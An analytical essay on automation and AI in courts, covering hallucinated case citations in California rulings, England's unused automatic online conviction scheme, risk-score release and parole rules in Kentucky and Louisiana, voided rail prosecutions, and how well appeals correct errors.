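In a California dispute over a couple's dog, a lawyer for the ex-wife cited cases that didn't exist. The ex-husband's lawyer didn't notice and included them in a proposed order, which a court commissioner signed. In March 2026, an appeals court upheld the order because the ex-husband had lost the right to complain about citations his own lawyer had submitted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

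According to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases. The court also said that both courts and lawyers must verify the citations in every order. Saxena reports that Judge Campos reads the ruling as a warning that judges could face discipline for signing AI-generated work without checking it.

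The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* uses its title phrase to describe how the fake cases looked more trustworthy to the next reader each time somebody copied them into another legal document. Adding reviewers may therefore achieve little if each assumes that an earlier one has checked.

A warning doesn't always help either. In May 2026, another California appeals court found that a judge had relied on a fictitious case in a hearing about a protective order for a child, even though the opposing lawyer had quickly pointed out the error (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*).

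Most of these failures were discovered because a case didn't exist, a quotation was false, or a chatbot's message remained in the text. Such errors are easy to prove once someone looks for them, and Wingate's printed copies should expose most invented cases. The omission of the second witness in the theft example is much harder to notice. A draft that ignored her could still cite only genuine cases and quote them accurately, so a judge might check every citation and sign it.

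A defendant's lawyer who knows the file could notice the omission. But if the judge hasn't disclosed that AI wrote the draft, the lawyer may assume that the judge considered the witness's testimony and found it unconvincing. Los Angeles judges don't have to disclose their use of Learned Hand, because California's rules only require them to consider doing so.

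## What happens when no judge decides

A judge who signs an AI draft without opening the file still has the power to reject it, but some procedures give nobody that power. Kentucky's pretrial staff release some people from jail without calling a judge, and a Louisiana prisoner can be denied a parole hearing because of a risk score. Parliament has passed a law for England and Wales that lets a defendant plead guilty on a website and be convicted at once.

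The two American procedures combine a statistical score with a fixed rule about what follows from it. The English one uses only a list of offences and a set fine for each, with no score or prediction.

### Automatic online conviction, step by step

If a train passenger's phone battery dies before an inspector can check the ticket she bought on it, she has committed the offence of failing to produce a ticket, even if she never meant to avoid the fare. Under the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's 2017 fact sheet *Automatic online convictions and standard statutory penalty*, the prosecutor first decides whether her case is suitable, then sends her a written charge and a notice with a date for her reply. She logs on to a website, says she wants to plead guilty, and answers a series of questions. If her answers raise no difficulty, the site shows her the penalty and the other consequences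 of a conviction, and offers her the automatic option.

If she accepts, she pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and the penalty at the same time, under *Part I Criminal Jurisdiction and Procedure* (2023), the part of the law that contains the scheme. The *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (1980), which Parliament amended to create the procedure, makes her acceptance the conviction, and no magistrate sees the charge, the evidence or the plea.

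The penalty is the same for everyone who commits the offence. The government's draft regulations, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), set the fine for travelling by train without a valid ticket at £66. A 40 percent surcharge adds £26.40, and the prosecutor, not a court, can add up to £10 in compensation. The woman would pay up to £102.40, plus a standard sum for the cost of prosecuting her. The draft also sets fines of £80 for the same offence on a tram and £123 for fishing with a rod but no licence.

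She could change her mind during a short cooling-off period. After that, she couldn't bring an ordinary appeal against the conviction, though a magistrates' court could set it aside if it considered the conviction unjust.

A magistrate who heard about the battery might impose a token penalty. The website cannot take it into account, so to mention it she would have to decline the automatic option and have a magistrate deal with her case.

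### A law that nobody seems to have used

The procedure came into force on 7 November 2023. Prosecutors can offer it only to adults and companies, and only for offences that don't carry a prison sentence. Ministers must also list each offence in regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve.

The government put draft regulations for the three ticket and fishing offences before Parliament on 4 December 2023 and withdrew them on 23 January 2024. The entry in UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023) includes the words "Instrument cannot become law". No later regulations appear to have replaced them. Prosecutors cannot offer automatic convictions without a list of offences, so nobody seems to have received one.

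Parliament's entry doesn't give a reason for the withdrawal. The evidence about automatic conviction therefore consists of the government's forecasts, critics' objections, and the record of an older procedure that ministers used as the basis for the plan.

### A saving that the government's own figures don't show

Ministers mainly wanted to save court time. About 890,000 cases a year, half of all cases in the magistrates' courts, involved minor offences that had no identifiable victim and could not lead to prison. In *Automatic online convictions/standard statutory penalty* (2017), an assessment of costs and benefits, Ministry of Justice officials called the simplest of these cases a disproportionate use of magistrates' time. Saving money was also a stated aim of the wider court reforms. In *Transforming our justice system*, the Ministry promised that they would bring "better value for the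 taxpayer".

For the first three offences, however, the ministry expected to lose money. About 8,000 people a year pleaded guilty to them, and officials predicted that some 2,000 would choose the website. The courts would lose up to £1.3 million in fines over ten years. Officials put the staff saving at £0.03 million in the text of the assessment and £0.30 million in its summary sheet. The larger figure fits the sheet's annual average of £40,000, but both are far smaller than the predicted loss. Officials also left out the cost of the website because they couldn't separate it from the rest of the court technology budget.

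The loss comes from which defendants would choose a standard fine. Magistrates adjust fines to what a defendant can afford, and the ministry assumed that the standard fine would equal the average, which was £195 for rail fare evasion in 2016. A defendant whom a magistrate would fine £300 saves £105 by using the website. If a magistrate would fine the defendant only £100, it is better to decline the standard fine, and the ministry planned to tell defendants on low incomes this. If everyone chose sensibly, the state would give discounts to people who could afford larger fines and collect nothing extra from anyone else.

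Officials also tested what would happen if people used the website even when a magistrate would have fined them up to £50 less. In that scenario, the share of tram defendants who chose the website rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the total loss of fines fell from £1.29 million to £0.54 million. Some people might knowingly pay more to settle the matter quickly. But because these choices reduce the loss, a court service short of money would have a reason not to make the warning to poorer defendants too prominent.

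By 2024, the Ministry of Justice had lowered the proposed fine for the train offence to £66. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024), the ministry expected an initial loss of £168,000 and savings only "as more offences get added to the system". It planned to review the scheme within two years, with a view to adding more offences. So the financial case for the scheme depended on extending it beyond the offences ministers used to introduce it.

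Even the larger estimate of the staff saving, £40,000 for 2,000 defendants, is only £20 per case. Suppose a wrongful conviction does £1,000 of harm by losing someone their job or raising their insurance premiums. By Posner's test, 2 more wrongful convictions in every 100 cases would cancel the saving.

### "Sentenced by a computer or algorithm"

According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the ministry insisted in 2017 that no one convicted online would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", because regulations would fix the penalty for each offence. This fairly answers the concern that a program like COMPAS would assess fare dodgers, since people would choose the amount and anyone could read it in advance.

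But the website would be an algorithm in the plain sense of the word, a set of steps that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. No neutral person would look at the case. Only the prosecutor and the defendant would consider it, and although the prosecutor could drop it, she works for the side that wants the conviction.

That last fact is also the best argument for the scheme, because a man who skipped the fare knows what he did better than any magistrate could. He may prefer to pay £100 from home and be done with it. People can settle parking tickets in much the same way. Most people who answered the government's consultation accepted the principle, but 20 percent opposed it, some because they thought defendants should have a court hearing.

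JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022) urged Parliament to remove the procedure from the bill. JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights organisation, told peers that online services can help people who find courts daunting or hard to reach. But it objected that taking out the magistrate would remove the only independent check on fairness, and that a quick website would encourage people to plead guilty for convenience even when they had an arguable defence. A conviction can affect travel, insurance and work. The government had refused to provide legal advice because many people already face such charges without a lawyer. The ministry would instead have advised users to consult Citizens Advice or a lawyer before accepting. Only 40 percent of those who answered the consultation thought the safeguards adequate.

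Transform Justice's *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021) raised a similar doubt about whether defendants would know enough to decide whether to give up a hearing. The woman with the dead battery, for example, may click "guilty" because she had no ticket to show, without realising that the reason might matter to a court. Advice would help her more than it would help the man who skipped his fare, but she is no more likely than he is to look for it.

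JUSTICE also worried about which offences might be added later. The first three don't normally go on the national police computer, but the law would let ministers add some that do, such as being drunk in public or breaking the conditions of a protest march. Guilt in these cases depends more on circumstances. For example, whether a marcher broke a condition may depend on what the police told her and whether she could hear it, which a yes-or-no plea leaves out. The ministry said it would exclude offences that are complicated to prove or in which magistrates use a lot of discretion, but the Act doesn't require this.

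### What a magistrate misses on paper

In the older procedure, the single justice procedure, a person decides without a model but has very little to review. Parliament created it in 2015 for the same kinds of minor offence, again to save the time and expense of hearings, many of which defendants didn't attend. Prosecutors use it for offences such as driving without insurance or watching television without a licence. The prosecutor posts a charge and a statement of the facts, and the defendant has 21 days to reply. If he pleads not guilty, he gets an ordinary trial. If he pleads guilty or doesn't answer, one magistrate, with a legal adviser, reads the papers in private and decides.

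In 2020, about 71 percent of defendants entered no plea, according to JUSTICE. For offences under the emergency coronavirus law, it was close to 90 percent. Some of these people may have ignored the letter, but others never received it, including women whose letters prosecutors had sent to the wrong address. The verdict also arrives by post, so a defendant may not learn about a fine until somebody comes to collect it.

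When a defendant doesn't reply, the sentence is also less accurate. At the time of the ministry's 2017 assessment, sentencing guidelines directed magistrates to assume that such a defendant earned £440 a week. A man living on a quarter of that would get a fine meant for someone much better off, because the magistrate, who has the authority to adjust it, wouldn't know his income.

JUSTICE fears that automatic conviction would have the same problem. In one respect it wouldn't, because a defendant has to accept an automatic conviction, so he can't receive one just by failing to open a letter. If he doesn't reply, his case goes to the single magistrate, so the website would neither help nor convict the 71 percent.

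A false record of a guilty plea is a greater danger. In the summer of 2021, it emerged that a fault in the courts service's systems had wrongly recorded guilty pleas for more than 5,000 people. JUSTICE doesn't link the fault specifically to the single justice procedure, but a magistrate who decides on paper is badly placed to catch such an error because the defendant isn't there to correct it. Under automatic conviction, no magistrate would review the case, and the defendant would be convicted on the recorded plea. The Act adds to the risk by treating a plea that purports to come from the defendant as hers. If someone else filled in the form in her name, she would have to ask a court to undo the result.

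### The void rail prosecutions

The single justice procedure's largest known failure was legal rather than technical. A 2016 order allows train companies to use the procedure for certain railway offences. *Prosecutions for rail fare avoidance*, by the legal blogger obiterj (2024), explains that the order doesn't cover fare offences under section 5 of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889. Northern, a train company in the north of England, still used the procedure to prosecute people for these offences 28,631 times between August 2020 and May 2024, or about 21 times a day.

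The chief magistrate, Paul Goldspring, ruled on six test cases in August 2024. Goldspring (2024) wrote in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie* that the problem became known through the Department for Transport. It does not seem to have come to light because magistrates were turning the cases away. Northern and another company, Greater Anglia, conceded that they should not have used the procedure. Goldspring declared the prosecutions invalid and said that fines and costs should be refunded, the Law Gazette reported.

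At a later hearing, Goldspring declared void all of Northern's prosecutions and 41 brought by TransPennine Express, 28,672 in total. The hearing took two minutes, according to The Independent's *More than 28,000 rail fare evasion prosecutions quashed*. The total for all the companies involved may be much higher. Goldspring said before his ruling that it could be close to 75,000, The Independent reported, and *Rail test case voids 74,000 ‘failure to produce a ticket’ prosecutions*, an article by the law firm JMW, gives a figure of 74,000 across four companies.

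Many of these passengers probably had travelled without a ticket, and a proper court might have convicted them. The failure is still strong evidence that the review was poor. A magistrate or her adviser could have found the mistake by comparing the charge with a list, without hearing a witness or judging anyone's honesty. In thousands of cases they either didn't do this or didn't act on what they found.

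The withdrawn regulations for automatic conviction listed a different ticket offence, one in the railway byelaws, so a properly built website would have rejected every charge under the 1889 Act from the first day. Software can easily check charges against a list, which people find tedious, and courts could add such a check to the existing procedure without removing the magistrate. But if a programmer enters the wrong offence in the list, the software will accept every charge for it, and nobody later in the process will have a reason to look.

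The two-minute hearing also shows how quickly a court can correct a mistake that is the same in every case, since Goldspring didn't have to read 28,672 files. If magistrates had instead fined thousands of people too much because they hadn't heard each person's different circumstances, no single ruling could have corrected all the fines.

### A score that releases and a score that bars

Kentucky and Louisiana both use a risk score so that officials don't have to hold a hearing, Kentucky when it releases people and Louisiana when it keeps them in prison.

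Letting someone go within hours saves a jail bed and a judge's time, so money is a plausible motive for Kentucky's automatic releases, though not a stated one.

Louisiana's stated reason for its law, efficiency, sounds more like cost. But saving money probably wasn't the law's main effect. The parole board held 1,071 fewer hearings in Governor Landry's first two years than in the two years before. If each hearing cost $1,000 (an invented figure), the state saved about $1.07 million. Keeping a person in prison costs $34,800 a year more than supervising them on parole, so the saving disappears if 31 prisoners stay one more year, or about 3 for every 100 hearings the board didn't hold.

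An additional prisoner may cost less than the average, because the state already pays for the guards and the building. If each one costs only a third as much, it takes 106 additional prisoners to cancel the saving, or about one in ten. The new law did not cause all of the missing hearings, but this doesn't fix the argument, because if the law removed fewer hearings, it also saved less money.

A legislature that mainly wanted to save money could have used the same scores to release eligible low-scoring prisoners without a hearing, leaving the board to consider the rest. Louisiana's lawmakers instead kept the hearing for people with low scores and abolished it for the others, which makes sense if they cared more about preventing releases than about spending. They may have believed that longer imprisonment would prevent enough crime to justify the cost. To support that claim about public safety,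 they would have to show that the board had been releasing the wrong people, since it could already take a high score into account.

### Who has to object

The three automatic procedures leave different people to find and correct a mistake.

| | Kentucky: automatic release | Louisiana: automatic bar on a parole hearing | England and Wales: automatic conviction (not yet in use) |
|---|---|---|---|
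| **What a mistake does** | Frees someone a judge would have held | Keeps in prison someone the board would have released | Convicts someone whom a court would have acquitted or treated more leniently |
| **Who has a reason to object** | Police, prosecutors and victims | The prisoner | The defendant |
| **What can follow** | A court can change the terms of release | Nobody who could grant a hearing looks at the case | A court can set the conviction aside if it is unjust |

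A mistaken automatic release favours the person whose liberty is at stake, and the people who want it corrected are mostly officials who know the courts and are paid to use them. After a mistaken automatic conviction or refusal, the person harmed has to discover the mistake, find out who can correct it and persuade them to act. Often he has no lawyer, and in Louisiana he is also in prison. So even if both kinds of mistake are equally common, many more of the wrongful convictions and refusals can go uncorrected.

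Mistaken releases are also easier to reverse than mistaken detentions, at least for the person released. A court can send him back to jail, but it can't return a year to a prisoner who should have been on parole. However, he may injure someone while he is free, and that harm can be worse than a needless week in jail. So there is reason to automate leniency before punishment, but not to release everyone automatically. Kentucky's rule reflects this by depending on the charge as well as the score and leaving most felonies to judges.

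Automatic conviction falls between the two American procedures. It punishes people, but the sums are small and only those who accept the punishment receive it, whereas a prisoner whose score bars him from a hearing has not agreed to anything. How much weight a defendant's agreement deserves depends on whether she knew her other options, so the dispute over legal advice matters more than whether the website counts as an algorithm.

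A court that automates only the favourable decisions can still keep much of the savings. In Albright's data, nine in ten Kentucky bail cases scored low or moderate risk. Many of these involved charges too serious for automatic release, but where most people are low risk, a court can spare its judges a large share of hearings without using a formula to jail anyone.

Whether a program releases people or keeps them in prison also affects which of its mistakes the state can see. Suppose a program releases 1,000 people and 100 of them miss court. The court records every missed date, so officials can see how often the program was wrong and move the cut-off. Now suppose a program denies 1,000 prisoners a hearing, and the board would have released 300 of them, 250 of whom would have stayed out of trouble. The state has no record of those 250 mistakes, because the prisoners were never released. It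 pays about $8.7 million a year to keep them in prison, which appears in its accounts as an ordinary prison cost.

Officials tend to correct only the mistakes they see. A crime by someone released automatically can reach the newspapers and lead to demands for a stricter rule. When the rule keeps an elderly prisoner inside who would have lived quietly with his family, the newspapers don't cover it unless a reporter goes looking for him, as happened with Calvin Alexander. A state that uses a score to bar prisoners from hearings could find more of these mistakes by giving a random sample of the barred prisoners a hearing anyway and recording how many the board released and how they fared. The state would have to pay for the hearings, and some of the people released might commit new crimes, but without the hearings it can't tell how many prisoners the rule is keeping inside unnecessarily.

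## Whether appeals catch the errors

A court that makes a few more mistakes to decide cases cheaply does less harm if a higher court later corrects them. But a higher court usually acts only when somebody appeals, and after a wrongful conviction or refusal, the person who lost must be the one to do it. The number of errors caught therefore depends on what that person knows and can afford, and on how much the higher court is willing to reconsider.

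### Why appeals can correct errors cheaply

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a state may prefer to spend money on appeals instead of better trials. The losing side often knows something about whether the decision was wrong. Better trials cost more in every case, while an appeal court hears only the cases that are appealed. Shavell also uses the losing side's knowledge to explain why the law lets that side start an appeal instead of having higher courts choose which decisions to re-examine.

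Appeals work best when people with good complaints bring them and other people don't. A defendant who thinks only about what he stands to gain will appeal when

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of appealing

Suppose that overturning a conviction is worth $4,000 to a defendant and that an appeal costs him $500. A wrongly convicted defendant with a 50 percent chance of winning can expect to gain $2,000 before costs, so he appeals. A rightly convicted defendant with a 5 percent chance can expect only $200, so he doesn't. The appeal court then hears mostly wrongful convictions, without anyone screening the cases first.

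If a lawyer and a transcript raise the cost of an appeal to $2,500, the wrongly convicted man gives up too. He also gives up if he doesn't know anything went wrong. A clerk may have wrongly recorded that he missed a hearing, and if he never sees the record, he may estimate his chance of winning at 5 percent when it is really 50.

*A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* points out that in Shavell's model, only people with legitimate complaints appeal. In real courts, many people with legitimate complaints never appeal, and some people pursue hopeless appeals.

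### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose that a court decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. One in ten of the people wronged appeals, and half of those appeals succeed:

500 × 10% × 50% = 25

The other 475 mistakes stand. If all 50 appeals had succeeded, the higher court would still have corrected only 50 mistakes. If half of the people wronged had appealed and the success rate had stayed the same, it would have corrected 125.

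Suppose also that 95 of the 9,500 people whose cases were decided correctly appeal and lose, and that each appeal costs the public $2,000. The 145 appeals would then cost $290,000, or $11,600 for each mistake corrected. The court could instead pay $50 a case for a second person to check every decision before it takes effect. That would cost $500,000. If it caught 100 mistakes, the cost would be $5,000 per mistake, less than half the cost through appeals.

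The answer changes if people know when they have been wronged and can afford to appeal. If 80 percent of the people wronged appealed and 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, the higher court would correct 320 mistakes. Including the 95 hopeless appeals, all the appeals would cost $990,000, or about $3,100 per correction. A court that relies on appeals to justify a lighter first review therefore needs to know how many of the people it wrongs appeal.

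### When a model shaped the decision

A defendant can sometimes challenge a program's error without knowing that a program made it. If a ruling ignores one of his witnesses, his lawyer can raise that on appeal. Disclosure matters more when the ruling doesn't show the error, for instance when a score counts someone else's conviction. Eric Loomis knew his COMPAS score but not how the formula had weighed his past. Raúl Payalef's appeal judges found out about the AI only because a chatbot's message had been left in the judgment. The Los Angeles judges who are testing the drafting program Learned Hand don't have to disclose that they use it.

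The higher court also needs a record of how the judge used AI. A recording of the hearing helps, but it leaves out the score on the judge's screen, the question she typed into a chatbot, and the draft she received. A court can keep such records, since chat logs exist for JudgeGPT, the Pakistani judges' assistant. If the first AI draft went into the case file, a defence lawyer could compare it with the final ruling and see whether the judge had changed anything that mattered. Judges would probably resist this, because courts normally keep a judge's notes and early drafts private. Some judges might use unofficial tools to avoid leaving a record.

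Even when the defendant can show how the program influenced the decision, the higher court may defer to the judge. In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal changes a sentence if it is "manifestly excessive" or otherwise wrong in law or principle. Suppose a careful judge would have given a man 18 months in prison, but a mistaken risk score led her to give him 22. An appeal court that considers anything from 12 to 24 months reasonable will leave the sentence alone, even though the mistake added four months to it. Risk scores tend to move decisions within the range the law leaves to the judge, where appeal courts intervene least.

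In a full rehearing, the new court hears the evidence and reaches its own decision, so the defendant doesn't have to know or prove why the first court went wrong. This makes a rehearing well suited to correcting errors from a hidden formula or an undisclosed draft. It fails if the new court sees the same faulty score or gets its summary of the evidence from the same program.

Any kind of appeal can come too late. A man wrongly held for three weeks before trial gains little from a ruling in the tenth week. The higher court may also see no point in deciding whether to release somebody who has already gone home. If he pleaded guilty to get out of jail, his conviction remains, and he may have no grounds to challenge it because he admitted the offence. A late appeal against a conviction is more useful than a late appeal against detention, because it can still clear his name and help him find work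 after the punishment has ended.

American courts use risk scores most often in bail decisions, where appeals are likely to help least. These decisions are quick, and the detention may end before a higher court can act. The reasons given are also short, and one as brief as "flight risk", which was enough in Kentucky, leaves an appeal court little to examine. A review would have to happen within a day or two to prevent much of the harm from mistaken detention, which would make it closer to a second bail hearing than to an ordinary appeal.

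### When one fault causes all the errors

If one fault in a program, such as counting a missed hearing twice, causes 500 mistakes, a single appeal could in principle reopen all 500 cases. Supporters of automation can fairly count this as an advantage, because 500 separate mistakes by tired or hurried judges would each need their own appeal.

Suppose that 50 of the 500 people appeal and that each appeal has a 2 percent chance of exposing the shared fault. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is

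1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If exposing the fault led to all 500 mistakes being corrected, the expected number of corrections would be about 318, compared with 25 from separate appeals. But if each appeal has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so falls to about 5 percent, and the expected number of corrections falls to about 24.

The chance that an appeal catches an error depends on whether a court can see the error in one person's case. If the program counts a missed hearing twice, a lawyer who has the formula and her client's record can show it with simple arithmetic. If the formula overestimates the risk of everyone first arrested before the age of 16, no one can see the error in a single file. Someone has to compare the scores of many defendants with what those defendants later did, and a defendant appealing against one sentence has neither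 the data nor the money to do this. A public defender's office with thousands of clients is better placed to make the comparison.

For one appeal to help other defendants, the court must also describe the error in terms that apply to their cases. It may decide only that the judge gave the score too much weight, which helps one defendant and leaves the formula in use. Or it may approve the tool, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did with COMPAS in *Loomis*, subject to conditions. A later defendant who makes the same complaints about COMPAS has to overcome that ruling. A weak first appeal can therefore make the other 499 cases harder to reopen.

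Finally, the law has to provide a way to reopen those cases. The other defendants may have run out of time to appeal, and some may not know that the program affected their cases. The void rail prosecutions in England are an example of a good outcome, but that mistake was easy to see once someone looked, and the companies presumably knew whom they had prosecuted. To get the same result for a faulty risk score, a state would have to record which version of the formula each decision used and require a court or agency to notify the people affected.

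### Appeals against automatic convictions

Defendants convicted through the automatic online procedure in England and Wales would have fewer ways to challenge the result, because the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* bars them from appealing to the Crown Court against the conviction or the sentence. No offences have been approved for the procedure, so it has no known users.

The bar on appeals takes away less than it seems to. Defendants who plead guilty before magistrates in the ordinary way can appeal only against their sentence, because they have admitted the offence. People convicted online therefore mainly lose the right to have the Crown Court reconsider the penalty, and they saw the amount before they accepted it.

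Instead of appealing, a defendant can ask a magistrates' court to set the conviction aside because it is unjust. The train passenger with the dead phone battery would have to persuade the court that her conviction was unjust even though she had pleaded guilty. The Act's only exception to the bar on appeals is for a sentence imposed under part of section 16M, the section that contains the set-aside power. If the court used that provision to replace her fixed fine with a sentence of its own, she could appeal to the Crown Court against the new sentence.

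"Unjust" is a broad word, which helps the defendant because she doesn't have to find a legal error in a process that produced no reasons. But in Shavell's terms, she first needs to know that the decision was wrong, and this procedure is most likely to harm people who plead guilty because they don't realise they have a defence. The power to set convictions aside is more likely to help someone who discovers that another person filled in the form in her name, because she then knows that something is wrong.

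The small sums also discourage people from challenging decisions. Few would lose a day's pay and travel to court over a total bill of about £100, even if the same fault had affected thousands of others.

### The Courts and Tribunals Bill

Parliament is also considering a much wider limit on appeals, in the Courts and Tribunals Bill. The bill would reduce human review of human decisions to save court time and spare witnesses. Supporters of automation propose the same trade-off, although the bill itself doesn't automate anything.

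At present, a person convicted by magistrates can appeal to the Crown Court without giving a reason or asking permission, and a judge and two magistrates hear the case again. Under the bill, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 7* (2026), the record of a committee debate on 23 April, the defendant would first have to submit written grounds. A Crown Court judge would allow the appeal to proceed only if it was reasonably arguable. A single judge would then consider only the points for which the defendant had permission. A judge who found a conviction unsafe could order a new trial in the magistrates' court.

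The bill passed its third reading in the House of Commons on 13 October 2026 and was at report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). Parliament had listed no third reading in the Lords as of 2 December, so the bill was not yet law. In October, ministers dropped a plan for more trials by a judge alone, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The permission stage appears to remain in the bill, since JUSTICE still lists it on a page that includes briefings up to the Lords report stage.

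Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the committee that magistrates' courts are the only criminal courts whose decisions people can appeal automatically. Victims and witnesses may have to face a second trial for no good reason. She quoted evidence to the committee that people convicted of minor sexual assaults almost automatically appealed, expecting the victim not to come to court again. She also said that roughly 5,000 appeals against sentence made up about 4 percent of the Crown Court's new cases in 2025, and that the court needs the time for more serious cases. The Ministry of Justice says the court's backlog has grown to nearly 81,000 cases.

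The opposition's main argument was based on how often appeals succeed. Kieran Mullan, the Conservative justice spokesman, said that 40 to 42 percent of appeals against conviction and 44 to 47 percent of appeals against sentence succeed. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, cites Leveson in putting the success rate of appeals from magistrates at about 40 percent. At Mullan's rate, between 2,200 and 2,350 of the 5,000 sentence appeals in 2025 would have succeeded.

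Sackman said that defendants appeal in only 1 percent of magistrates' cases, which she took as a sign of confidence in the courts. But Mullan said that the courts make "meaningful errors in nearly half of the cases in which they are challenged". Together, these figures imply that appeals change the outcome of roughly 0.4 percent of all cases. Neither figure measures the mistakes in the 99 percent of cases that nobody appeals. Some successful appeals also don't correct a mistake, because the Crown Court may acquit a rightly convicted man if the victim can't face testifying again.

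### What a permission stage would save

A permission stage adds a cost to every application and saves the cost of a hearing for every application that the judge refuses. Let r be the cost of deciding whether to give permission, h the cost of a hearing, and q the share of applications that go forward. The new system is cheaper if

r + qh < h, or r < (1 − q) × h

If 45 percent of appeals deserve to succeed, a filter that never refuses a good one will let through that 45 percent plus some arguable appeals that later fail. Suppose 60 percent go forward and a hearing costs £1,000. The permission stage saves money only if it costs less than £400 per application, including the judge's time and any transcript the state pays for. Hearings limited to a few points should also be shorter, which helps the government's case. New trials after successful appeals would weaken it, since a rehearing now settles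 the matter at once.

Mullan argued that the saving would be small because these appeals are already much shorter than the Crown Court's other work. He said that recording hearings and supplying transcripts could cost more than the filter saves. He also said that the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, had rejected a permission stage and found no meaningful evidence that defendants abuse the current right to appeal. Jess Brown-Fuller, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, accepted that a very small minority do abuse it, but called the bill a blunt instrument.

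Under the model in Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), a legal system shouldn't use the appeals process when the chance of success is very low, should let the higher court decide whether to hear the appeal when the chance is in a middle range, and should allow a direct appeal when it is high. A success rate above 40 percent is unusually good evidence for a direct appeal, but it isn't conclusive, because the right cut-off depends on how much each stage costs and how much harm an uncorrected mistake does. An average of 40 percent could also combine many strong appeals with many hopeless ones. A permission stage makes most sense if a judge can tell the two apart from the papers at little expense.

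That is hard if the papers are bad. Most defendants in magistrates' courts have no lawyer, according to the Labour MP Yasmin Qureshi, who opposed the change to appeals. Mullan said that the income limit for legal aid is £22,325 in the magistrates' court and £37,500 in the Crown Court, so someone on £30,000 could have to write his own grounds of appeal. The bill provides for transcripts "on payment of a fee", according to an amendment quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 2* (2026). Brown-Fuller said that about half of prisoners are estimated to have a reading age below 11. A judge might refuse such people permission to appeal because they wrote badly, even if the magistrates had made a mistake.

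Sackman replied that judges could hold an oral hearing if they thought one necessary, and that a defendant could challenge a refusal in the High Court or apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The government didn't give defendants a right to renew a refused application at a hearing because it feared too many would use it. A defendant who couldn't write clear grounds in the application is unlikely to manage a High Court challenge alone.

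In June 2026, the Justice Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the ministry, said the government should consider delaying the change until it can assess the effect of its other reforms, which would give magistrates more serious and complicated cases (*MPs warn of ‘unrealistic’ demands on magistrates’ courts*). In a statement published by Westminster Brief, the committee also recommended waiting until recording works in every magistrates' court. APPEAL, a charity that opposes parts of the bill, welcomed the committee's finding that automatic rehearings play an important part in correcting wrongful outcomes (*Justice Commitee*, 2026).

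The change would matter more if magistrates came to rely on software. Today a defendant can get a rehearing without knowing that a program summarised his case badly. Under the bill, he would have to set out an arguable mistake in writing, and he couldn't identify a mistake in a summary or formula that he hadn't been shown. A recording of the hearing might help him show that the magistrates misunderstood a witness, but it wouldn't contain the summary they had read beforehand.

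### AI in the appeal court

Michigan's Supreme Court uses an AI tool called Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal, including criminal ones. A supreme court might look for savings here because it has to consider far more applications than it can accept. The justices still decide which appeals to hear.

How much human review remains depends on what the justices read. Suppose a 50-page application includes a good argument that the police searched the wrong house, but the program's summary leaves it out. The omission does little harm if a justice or her staff read the application anyway. But if they read only the summary when an application looks weak, they may refuse one that deserved a hearing.

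Such a mistake would be hard to detect because the case ends when a court wrongly refuses an appeal, whereas a court that wrongly accepts one discovers the weakness at the hearing and has wasted some time. If the refusal comes from a state's highest court, the defendant may also have no further recourse within the state's system. A court could measure how often this happens by having a lawyer read a random sample of refused applications in full, without seeing the program's summary, and record how many deserved a closer look.

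AI could also improve the screening of appeal applications. A tired clerk may miss an argument deep in a long application, and a program could search every application for arguments that clerks tend to overlook. This might help an unrepresented prisoner whose handwritten application makes a good point in the wrong place. Whether AI does more good than harm depends on how often it finds arguments that people miss and how often it causes them to miss arguments they would have found.

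A further danger arises when the trial court and the appeal court use the same kind of tool. Suppose that a trial court overlooks something important in 10 percent of cases and an appeal court would overlook it 20 percent of the time. If the two make unrelated mistakes, both overlook it in only 2 percent of cases:

10% × 20% = 2%

If both courts rely on programs that fail on the same documents, such as badly scanned witness statements, the appeal court may miss everything the trial court missed, and the figure rises to 10 percent. An appeal is valuable partly because a different person looks at the case. Two courts that use the same software lose some of that protection, even though each has its own judges. They could restore some of it by using different tools or having the appeal court work from the original file.

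### Why fewer appeals don't prove better decisions

A government that introduces AI may cite a fall in appeals as evidence that decisions have improved, and it may be right. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal makes judges decide better because they want to avoid one. If the threat works perfectly, few people appeal, and the small number is a sign of success.

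The number of appeals also falls when people stop noticing mistakes or can't afford to challenge them. The table shows two hypothetical years in a court that decides 10,000 cases a year and starts using AI drafts in the second year. For simplicity, the example includes appeals only from people who were wronged.

| | Before AI drafts | After AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 800 |
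| Share of people wronged who appeal | 10% | 5% |
| **Appeals** | **50** | **40** |
| Corrected, if half succeed | 25 | 20 |
| **Mistakes left standing** | **475** | **780** |

Appeals fall by a fifth while mistakes rise by more than half. This could happen if the drafts gave wrong decisions more convincing reasons. A defendant who reads a muddled ruling may suspect that the judge misunderstood him, but a fluent one may persuade him or his lawyer that an appeal is hopeless. Clear reasons can also show a defendant that the court considered his argument properly, and he may then drop a bad appeal. The appeal rate would fall in both cases.

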